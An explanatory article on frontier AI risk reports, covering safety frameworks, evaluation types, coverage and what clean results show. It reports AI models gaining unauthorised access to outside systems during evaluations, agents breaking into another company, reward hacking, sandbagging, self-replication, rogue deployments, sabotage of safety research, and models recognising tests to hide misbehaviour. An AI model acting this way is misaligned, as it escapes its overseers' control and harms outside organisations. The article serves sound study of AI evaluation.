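# What frontier AI risk reports test and what they leave out

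## What frontier risk reports are and who publishes them

Frontier AI risk reports are public documents about the severe harms that the most capable AI models could cause or help people cause. The companies that build the models write most of these reports, and government institutes and independent research groups write others. A typical report describes tests and their results in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and explains the protections around the model. The practice took shape in 2023, when a few companies adopted it voluntarily. California and the European Union have since written parts of it into their rules.

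A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it has long since stopped being one. Frontier models are hard to assess because they are general-purpose. A regulator can ask for trials of a drug's intended use, but a model that writes code, answers chemistry questions and operates a computer has no defined list of uses, so somebody has to decide which dangers to test for.

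### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A developer largely makes that decision in its safety framework, a standing policy that sets out which dangers it tests for and how it responds when a model reaches a threshold, meaning a specified level of capability or risk. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve of these frameworks, including OpenAI's, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI describes a "High" and a "Critical" level of capability for each risk domain, a class of harm, such as cyber offence, that it assesses as a unit. It commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

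Staff and outside testers then run the tests, and the developer publishes the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model and also describes the tests and safeguards. If the process works, a reader can trace a risk such as cyber offence from the level set in the framework, through the tests, to the card's record of whether the model reached that level and what the company did about it.

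METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting development in only eight. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds, so readers have none to compare those companies' test results with. Several developers have revised their frameworks since. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices, the assessors noted fuller versions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but complained that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

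A risk report is a recurring assessment of the dangers of one or more models, by a developer or an outside body. It shares much of its content with a system card, but comes out on a schedule rather than with a product launch. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Each report covers all the models Anthropic offers to the public on a given date, along with some that only its staff use. Anthropic also commits itself to a judgement, which it cannot make from test scores alone, about how much risk remains after its protections and whether the benefits justify that risk.

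### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Suppose somebody asks a model to help break into a hospital's computer network. Evaluators test separately whether the model could do it, whether it would, and whether anything would stop it.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers might build a practice network with known weaknesses, connect the model to ordinary hacking tools, and record how far it gets. They often prefer a version the developer has not trained to refuse, because a refusal would hide the skill they want to measure.

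Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do. Testers might plainly ask the version that customers use for help with a cyberattack and count how often it helps. They can also give the model a task that it could finish fastest by breaking into another machine, without asking it to do so, and see whether it does.

Safeguard evaluations measure how well a model's protections hold against someone determined to get around them. Testers disguise a harmful request as a training exercise, split it into harmless-looking pieces, or search for a jailbreak, which is wording that gets past the model's refusals. They also attack the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

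The results can differ. A model might be able to break into the network, refuse nearly every plain request to do so, and still comply after an afternoon of rephrasing. Its low rate of compliance with plain requests would then be a poor measure of the danger from a patient attacker.

The tests that matter most to a safety argument vary with the threat. For the production of known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic relies on classifiers, access controls and rewards for people who report jailbreaks, so its case for safety depends on safeguard evaluations. For misalignment, in which a model pursues ends that its developers did not intend, the early case can rest on the model's inability to carry out serious sabotage unnoticed. As that inability becomes harder to show, Anthropic expects to need evidence about propensity, along with monitoring and restrictions on what the model can access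 inside the company.

### Elicitation and uplift

A capability test gives stronger evidence when the model succeeds than when it fails, because a failure may only mean that the testers handled the model badly. Elicitation is the testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability. It includes better instructions, more attempts, extra training for the task, and a better scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A model with one attempt and no command line may fail at an intrusion that it would complete with a command line and fifty attempts.

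Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and a developer testing its own product has no commercial reason to correct the error. METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks state an intention to elicit full capability. So two system cards may both place a model below a threshold even though the developers put very different amounts of effort into eliciting its capabilities.

Uplift is the help a model gives a person beyond what they could do without it, using tools such as a search engine, textbooks and other software. Even a well-elicited score doesn't show how much uplift a criminal would get. The direct way to measure uplift is a trial that compares a group with the model to a group without it. In a hypothetical trial where 10 of 50 novices finished a task without the model and 25 of 50 finished it with the model, the uplift would be 30 percentage points. METR describes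 trials of this kind with novices in Anthropic's evaluation of an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The comparison depends on what "without it" means, and developers have chosen different baselines. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A model could add little to what a 2023 model already gave a user and still add a great deal to the tools of 2021. All three baselines are fixed, which is useful because if each new model were compared only with the last, many small gains could add up to a large one without any single model showing much uplift.

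### Who publishes, how often, and with what access

Developers publish their reports when they release a model. The newsletter *AI #190* by thezvi, for instance, records that Google published a safety report with its Gemini 4 Argon model in autumn 2026. Reports therefore come out as often as models do, which can mean several a year from one company. The developer has more access than any outsider, since it holds the model, the intermediate versions from training and the logs of its use. It also has a product to sell, and it decides what the report includes.

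Anthropic's risk reports are the main example of a developer publishing on a schedule. Anthropic used the 186-page August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), to disclose a model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic had not released this "Model 2", but its staff were already using it heavily to write software and generate training data. A report tied to the model's release would have come too late to inform the public about that use. Anthropic's policy also provides for an extra analysis between reports, within 30 days, if the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed.

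Anthropic's experts draft these reports, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve them. Anthropic requires outside review when a report both covers models past its threshold for automated AI research and is so heavily redacted that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The company and its governing bodies decide whether both conditions hold. One of those bodies, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also request an outside review of a whole report or of single sections, and Anthropic may keep that review private.

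METR reviewed two sections of the August report, with different access for each. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also supplied extensive non-public data. The METR reviewers agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic and METR evidently interpreted the threshold differently despite sharing much of the same evidence, which is a reason to have more than one party assess it.

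One government publisher is the UK AI Security Institute, a research body that tests some frontier models before release, by arrangement with their developers. It publishes on particular models and questions when the work is finished, not on a fixed schedule. According to a one-line item in thezvi's newsletter, the institute regained access in autumn 2026, which suggests that it had lost some, so a government tester's access is best treated as provisional.

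Independent monitors range from groups that compare published documents to groups, such as METR, that test the models themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This access included raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. METR examined whether a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission, was possible. An agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps by using tools, with limited human direction. METR judged that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust.

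That is unusually deep access for an outsider, and METR is open about the concessions it made to get it. Any of the four companies could have quietly withdrawn before approving the use of its private information. The companies could also redact that information, and METR flagged only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. However, the companies had no right to approve the final text, and METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

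METR designed the exercise to be repeated, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second one, from August to October 2026. The same page lists fifteen evaluation reports on particular models, published at irregular intervals since March 2023. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with developers. The other three, which had no company involvement, cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR takes no payment for this work, although companies provide access to their models and let METR use them for free. An outside tester still needs the developer's consent to test a closed model before release.

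### From voluntary cards to legal duties

OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and METR's list of evaluations begins in the same month, with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. These early documents described tests, but no published framework had set out in advance which results would matter. METR proposed such frameworks that year, and Anthropic published the first version of its own in September 2023.

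Governments then took up the idea. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary promise to publish how they would evaluate their models for severe risks and limit those risks. Four more companies joined later. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) counts twelve companies with published frameworks. Of the remaining eight signatories, according to METR's undated list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six had published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on devices.

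Developers began publishing recurring risk reports later still. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". The report was published as practice for obligations that Anthropic might take on. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made risk reports a requirement, and the company issued its first report under that version.

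By then legislators had begun to build on the voluntary documents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign as a way to meet their duties under the AI Act, calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. A developer's voluntary policy and its legal compliance documents can differ. For example, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its own policy and addresses California's statutory definition in a separate compliance framework.

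## What coverage means and how it is measured

An assessment's coverage is the share of the possible danger that its tests examine. Coverage matters because California's law and the European code both rely on tests that developers run themselves. Chapter headings are a poor guide to it. A system card may have a chapter on cyber offence even though the testers only tried the model in a chat window, without tools. Tests that use only typed requests can also miss dangerous behaviour, because a model that refuses a typed request might comply when the same words appear in a photograph.

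### A grid of possible tests

We can picture coverage as a grid with four dimensions: the risk domain, the modality, the system set-up and the stage of the model's life. Modality means the kind of input or output, such as text, images, audio or the movements of a robot. The set-up may be a bare model that answers prompts, an agent with tools, or a group of agents working together. The stages are training, internal use by the developer's staff, release, and the period after release, when customers attach new tools and the developer changes the safeguards. Each combination is a cell, and an assessment covers a cell if somebody tested it.

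A hypothetical developer lists five domains, four modalities, three set-ups and three stages (everything before release, the release itself and the period after it), which makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 cells. Before release, its staff test all five domains on the bare model in text, and two of them also on an agent in text. They have tested 7 cells, or about 4%.

This percentage means little by itself. Some of the 173 untested cells involve almost no danger. For example, few people worry about a bare model that explains radiological weapons by audio alone but not in text. A test also gives some information about neighbouring cells. If the developer releases the model unchanged, a text test from the week before is still relevant to the released version. The percentage also depends on how finely the developer divides the grid. Adding a fifth modality would expand the grid to 225 cells and lower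 coverage to 3% with the same number of tests.

A better measure would weight each cell by the likelihood and severity of its harm. If the seven tested cells held 60% of the expected harm, weighted coverage would be 60%. But the weights are themselves estimates of risk, and they are least reliable for cells that nobody has examined. The grid is therefore more useful for asking a developer why a particular cell is empty than for ranking developers by coverage percentage.

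### Breadth, depth and validity

The breadth of an assessment is the number of cells that testers reach. Depth is how hard they search each cell, including the number of attempts, the skill of the testers and the quality of the elicitation. Validity is whether a test measures the danger it is meant to measure. A developer could easily achieve breadth by putting twenty multiple-choice questions in every cell, but would learn very little from the answers.

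Validity is hard to judge from scores, especially very high ones. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports scores out of 5 on a set of alignment scenarios. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, averaged 4.66, and the weakest models averaged 2.92. Scores on harmful content and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test) were clustered near the top of the scale, and the researchers could not tell whether current models handle these situations well or the scenarios need more work.

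Capability tests can also hit a ceiling, which weakens the argument for safety. Once a model passes every task, the test can no longer show that it lacks the ability, even though the test still counts as coverage. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have reached this point. The company still rates the risk as low, but the blogger thinks it does so with noticeably less conviction.

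### Stated and effective coverage

Stated coverage is what a developer says it tested, while effective coverage is the range of dangers its tests could have detected if present. Readers can usually work out stated coverage from a report, but they can rarely check effective coverage.

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models is a documented example of the difference. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. It had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic later explained that it had used an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and little time, and that the agent had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while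 assembling material for METR, and then found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody outside the company could have known from the first announcement that transcripts were missing. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic began the search only after events at OpenAI prompted it, so its ordinary monitoring had not caught the incidents either.

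Safeguards can have the same gap. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. While this was happening, a tester could have attacked the filters for weeks and correctly reported that they held, even though a large volume of traffic bypassed them.

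### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the hardest case for effective coverage. If the model then behaves better than it would in real use, the developer counts the risk as tested but draws the wrong conclusion about it. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, treats this as a key issue for alignment evaluations and for model evaluations more broadly. It built a tool that simulates realistic deployment and used it to examine whether Opus 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 would sabotage research on the safety of future models. More realism should make a test harder to recognise, but testers still need a way to tell whether the model recognised it.

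Evaluators can check whether a model suspects it is being tested by reading what it writes while it works, or by examining its internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's findings from both methods for Claude Mythos Preview. In an automated audit, the model made about 30% more written remarks about being in a test than Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed this mostly to more refusals and to a change in how the model phrased them. The internal analysis suggested that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite, the model had considered that it might be in a test, whether or not it wrote this down.

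A model can suspect a test and behave as usual, so the 29% isn't a rate of deception. But it is a reason not to assume that a model is unaware of a test just because it doesn't mention one. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experimental scenarios, cautions that a model's failure to mention a test is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

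Anthropic has discussed evaluation awareness openly for some time. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 gives the topic its own section, within the argument that the model could not undermine the alignment assessment. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported improvement over Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures, but also "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". Readers cannot fully separate these two findings, because if the newer model recognises tests more often, that may explain some of the improvement.

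Anthropic says in its August 2026 risk report that evaluation awareness only partially undermines its alignment assessments. thezvi argues that it could undermine them quite a bit, and a lot more if the model is dangerously misaligned. Recognising a test doesn't distort the results much when a model is well-behaved, but a misaligned model could use that recognition to hide the behaviour the test is meant to find. Testers may therefore measure a reassuring detection rate on ordinary misbehaviour that does not apply to dangerous misalignment, the case that worries them most.

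Anthropic's main answer is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Its evidence suggests that they are bad at reasoning opaquely, at keeping their plans out of the text they write while working, and at disguising their actions. The company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. thezvi notes that this evidence also comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise, but finds some reassurance in Anthropic's other evidence. The argument is partly circular but still has some value. To hide such capabilities, a model would have to perform consistently badly on many different tests of concealment, which becomes less plausible as the number of tests grows, unless a model that recognises one test tends to recognise them all.

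### What a clean report supports

A short calculation shows how much comfort a reader can take from a report that found nothing. Suppose a model has a serious hazard with probability p. If the hazard exists, it lies in a tested cell with probability q, and if it lies there, the tests detect it with probability s. Assume that the tests never raise a false alarm. The probability that the hazard exists and the tests find it is pqs, so a clean report has probability 1 − pqs. The probability that the hazard exists and the report is clean anyway is p(1 − qs). The probability that the hazard exists, given a clean report, is therefore:

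p(1 − qs) / (1 − pqs)

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 are hazardous, so p is 0.10, and the tests detect 80% of the hazards within their reach. If the tests reach 30% of the hazards, they find 24. That leaves 976 models with clean reports, of which 76, or 7.8%, are hazardous. If the tests reach 90% of the hazards, they find 72, and 28 of the 928 models with clean reports, or 3.0%, are hazardous. For the invented developer above, q would be about 0.04 if the hazard were equally likely to lie in any of the 180 cells. A clean report would then lower the probability that its model is hazardous from 10% to 9.7%.

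The formula uses q and s only as a product, qs, which measures effective coverage. Broad but weak testing can therefore lower the probability of a hazard as little as narrow but strong testing does. With q at 0.9 and s at 0.3, the probability remaining after a clean report is 7.5%. Better detection helps more when testing is broad. When q is 0.9, perfect detection lowers the remaining probability from 3.0% to 1.1%, but when q is 0.3, it lowers it only from 7.8% to 7.2%, because most hazards fall outside what is tested.

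Nobody knows these numbers for a real model, but developers still take positions on them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered only a small number of catastrophic risks that the company considered particularly salient. That is a sensible use of effort, and a clean result therefore barely changes the probability of other hazards. In August, Anthropic claimed that its threat modelling for misalignment was sufficient. It had listed eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company or planting backdoors in code to help later models. In effect, Anthropic was claiming that q is close to 1 for misalignment. thezvi rejects the claim because a developer prepares for the pathways it has listed. Success against those pathways would be evidence about unlisted ones only if the developer had not prepared for the listed ones specifically.

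Testers can estimate s for a capability test by trying it on people or models known to have the skill. If professional hackers fail a hacking test, a model's failure on it doesn't show that the model can't hack. Alignment testers have no such supply of known cases. Researchers can deliberately train a misaligned model and see whether the tests catch it, but its misalignment may be cruder than the kind that would arise in ordinary training. Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 cites the difficulty of producing coherently or subtly misaligned research models as a reason to expect that ordinary training has not produced one. That argument has some merit, but the same difficulty leaves testers with too few subtle cases to measure how often they would catch one.

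That is a good reason to treat s as poorly established for alignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of misalignment that describe models in human terms need stronger evidence before critical safety decisions can rest on them. With weak evidence, researchers may mistake a clumsy answer for scheming, which would break the formula's assumption of no false alarms, or they may miss scheming altogether. Anthropic acknowledges, in writing about its own research on fixing alignment failures, that evaluations such as Petri, an open-source testing tool, are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that some failures may be so rare or recent that no benchmark exists for them.

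Running more tests does not necessarily raise a low s. Suppose a single test has a 40% chance of exposing a hazard. Ten independent tests would expose it more than 99% of the time. But if the hazardous model recognises the whole suite 60% of the time and behaves well throughout, ten tests would still expose the hazard only 40% of the time. Similarly, if s would be 0.8 without evaluation awareness, but a hazardous model recognises half the time that it is being tested and then behaves well, s falls to 0.4. With q at 0.9, the probability that the model is hazardous despite a clean report then rises from 3.0% to 6.6%. The number of tests is therefore weak evidence of effective coverage, because a developer could run thousands of scenarios and still have this problem.

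### Mapping public benchmarks onto the European code

One way to measure stated coverage is to sort existing test questions by the danger they address. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) did this for public benchmarks in *Bench-2-CoP*. They chose five benchmarks from those reported in the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions. They then used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to match each question to any of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities from the EU's Code of Practice.

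To check the AI judge, human experts labelled 597 questions. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The researchers then decided which capabilities and propensities contribute to each of the code's four systemic risks, because the code does not specify this. The last column of the table counts only the questions about the dangerous ability itself.

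| Systemic risk | Questions assigned | Share of the corpus | On the dangerous ability itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 16 |

The 88.2% share overstates how well the industry covers manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the corpus, concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The 88.2% consists mostly of 104,640 questions on hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, and 56,249 on discriminatory bias. Many of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU, on which any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. The 88.2% is also a sum of category totals, so it may count questions that belong to several categories more than once.

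The low figures are questionable too. More than half of the CBRN total comes from questions that the judge labelled as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, nearly all of them in Humanity's Last Exam. The judge found 1,852 such questions there, as many as it labelled for hallucination and three fewer than for unreliability. It seems to have applied the same set of labels to most of this academic exam. For loss of control, 813 of the 844 questions come under misalignment with human intent, and those mostly test knowledge of ethical theories. The judge found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

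Prandi and colleagues argue that gaps this large would remain even if the judge made a fair number of errors. They are probably right, but the check of 597 questions does little to show it. There are 17 CBRN questions among nearly 195,000, so a sample of that size would probably contain none. The good kappa scores are therefore almost no evidence of how well the judge recognises rare categories.

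The choice of benchmarks matters more. The researchers' own survey listed SecureBio among the benchmarks that OpenAI and Anthropic used, but they left it out of the corpus, along with the specialised tests that developers run themselves or commission from groups such as METR. The 1.7% therefore doesn't measure the coverage of any company's biological testing. Counting questions is also a strange way to measure depth, since one attempt to break into a practice network may reveal more than a thousand exam questions on computer security would. The study does usefully establish that high scores on these popular benchmarks are not enough to show that a developer has assessed the code's systemic risks. Nearly all of this work falls in the grid's cells for a bare model in text, and even the 9,502 questions labelled as multimodal mostly describe a picture in words.

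### Comparing system cards

Another approach is to read the developers' documents side by side. Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are. Simula did not test the models or count the domains each card covers, and the published summary gives few numbers. The analysis therefore bears on how far a reader can trust a card's report that a domain was tested.

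Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on internal testing software or very large computing budgets, and others on configurations that Anthropic does not offer through its public interface. Similar practices are common at OpenAI and Google. Simula credits Anthropic with saying more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, but criticises it for no longer disclosing some contamination details.

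Simula's sharpest criticism is that the card puts bad results under a reassuring headline, which it considers the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence showed. In tests that Anthropic included in the card, the UK institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula also lists weaker protection against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document hijack the model, and poorer handling of self-harm. It sees comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

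The card partly supports this. In its opening pages, Anthropic writes that the two models generally perform similarly to earlier ones on harmful requests and user wellbeing, but acknowledges in the same paragraph some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. A reader who stopped after the first sentence would get the wrong impression, though Anthropic did report the regressions prominently.

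Simula also points to a background measure that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. If the model did poorly on a dangerous task in an independent test, the testers might not know whether it lacked the ability or the measure had lowered its performance. They could then wrongly report that the model lacks the ability.

### Reporting formats that would expose the gaps

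The missing information would be easier to see if reports followed *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that every evaluation report state who the evaluators were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The report should also justify its choices and state its assumptions and limitations. Several of these items correspond to the grid. A statement of scope would show whether testers examined a bare model or one with a scaffold. Obsolescence criteria would specify which changes make a result out of date, such as extra training or a new deployment context, and so show how far a pre-release test still applies after release.

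Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 if the report omitted it, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average over all items was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and scope (1.25), but averaged only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on how evaluators were selected and paid. Readers could therefore often learn what had been tested, but seldom whether the testers had enough access to find problems. Four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, which suggests that the company had no fixed standard. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report that said it had no review and justified this would get full marks for that item. The scores also predate the 2026 risk reports.

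Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) went further in *Evaluation Cards* and built a working system that collects published results and flags what is missing from them. Michael Riegler, who led the Simula analysis, appears to be a co-author. The system traces each score to the benchmark, the subset of questions and the scoring rule behind it. It also checks whether anyone published the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether different reports of the same score are comparable. This would expose the problem with the 88.2% for manipulation, because a reader could trace the figure to questions about general knowledge and social bias.

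Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers had given none of these settings and the outside parties had given 16.6%. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Those cases are a small and probably unrepresentative part of the data, and most of the benchmarks do not test for severe harm. But if organisations often disagree about a model's score on a public benchmark, there is little reason to assume that an outside party would agree with the developer's score on a private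 test of weapons knowledge that only the developer can run.

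## Which risk domains reports include and leave out

Publishers of frontier risk reports broadly agree on a short list of dangers: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. They disagree about many other risks, including manipulation, harm to users' mental health, bias and job losses. When a publisher leaves out a domain, every cell under it in the grid described earlier is empty, whatever the modality, set-up or stage.

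### Six publishers compared

The table below compares two developers with four other evaluators. The OpenAI column combines the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026). The Anthropic column describes the August 2026 risk report. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of tests on more than 30 systems. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published the second edition of its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in February 2026. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, assessed a single model in its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Gray Swan, a company that builds tools that test AI systems by attacking them, posts its results on a public website, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its column shows the site as it stood in early December 2026.

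"Tested" includes surveys as well as experiments on models. "Discussed" means the publisher raises the subject but doesn't treat it as a domain to assess. "Absent" means the publisher doesn't list the domain. "Not tracked" means the domain is outside the categories for which OpenAI sets capability thresholds.

| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Concordia AI | Gray Swan |
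|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tested | Tested | Tested | Absent | Tested | Tested (safeguards) |
| Cyber offence | Tested | Discussed | Tested | Tested | Tested | Only a general "Security" area |
| Automated AI research | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested, under loss of control | Absent |
| Misalignment and loss of control | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
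| Harmful manipulation | Not tracked | Absent | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Emotional reliance and similar effects on users | Tested, but not tracked | Absent | Tested | Absent | Absent | Tested |
| Bias | Not tracked | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Tested |
| Jobs and the environment | Not tracked | Jobs discussed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Misalignment and loss of control is the only domain marked "tested" in every column. Chemical and biological weapons are marked "tested" in every column except that of Shanghai AI Laboratory, which dropped them. All four outside evaluators test harmful manipulation, which means changing people's beliefs or behaviour by means that bypass or exploit their reasoning. Among developers, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, while OpenAI doesn't track it and Anthropic has no threat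 model for it.

None of the six reports tests for effects on jobs or the environment. The UK institute explains that it studies impacts closely tied to progress in AI capabilities and sets aside "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". That is a coherent choice for a security body, but it can leave out even a large harm because the harm is hard to trace to one model's abilities.

### Different tests under the same heading

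Publishers that list the same domain may test quite different things. For loss of control, the UK institute measures whether models can copy themselves to other computers and whether they can deliberately underperform in a test. Gray Swan's main published measure, averaged over 25 scenarios, is reward hacking, which it defines as cheating to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI checks, among other things, whether GPT-6 Astra obeys restrictions, deceives users about its coding work and responds to unexpected messages from other agents.

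A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of how a model would do on the others. Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Those rates don't show whether either model could copy itself. The best success rate on 11 of the UK institute's 20 self-replication evaluations rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Those figures measure capability, and the institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

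Tests for weapons risk vary in the same way. The UK institute studies how much models know and how much they help. It found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group with only the internet. Gray Swan's chemical and biological benchmarks test safeguards, and its headline number is the chance that a jailbreak works in one attempt. For GPT-6.2 Astra, this was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. Attackers can try repeatedly, and fifty independent attempts at 2.9% would have a 77% chance of at least one success. The real figure may be lower, because a model that resists one approach will probably resist similar ones.

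A publisher may also list a domain without testing every model in it. Gray Swan had published reports on 78 models by December 2026, but its reward-hacking benchmark covered 20 of them, and its chemical and biological benchmarks covered 54 each. Gray Swan had 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Anyone comparing those two models across all nine of Gray Swan's risk areas would have to check which results exist for both.

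A "tested" mark may also cover tests that current models have outgrown, as with Anthropic's task-based tests of automated AI research.

### What Anthropic's August 2026 report covers

Sources disagree on how many domains Anthropic's report covers. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated R&D, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists four, because it separates known weapons from novel ones. SiliconANGLE describes two, one for catastrophic harms and one for smaller hazards. That looks like a misreading, because Anthropic limits the whole report to catastrophic risks.

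How a report defines each risk domain matters more than how many domains it covers. Anthropic's misalignment domain covers a model that uses its access inside an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. It excludes sloppy code and unintentional mistakes. thezvi objects that this misses much of what went wrong at OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks the damage at OpenAI, which included corruption of its own training pipeline, was mostly incidental. If he is right, a developer could correctly rule out deliberate sabotage and still suffer the consequences that sabotage would have had.

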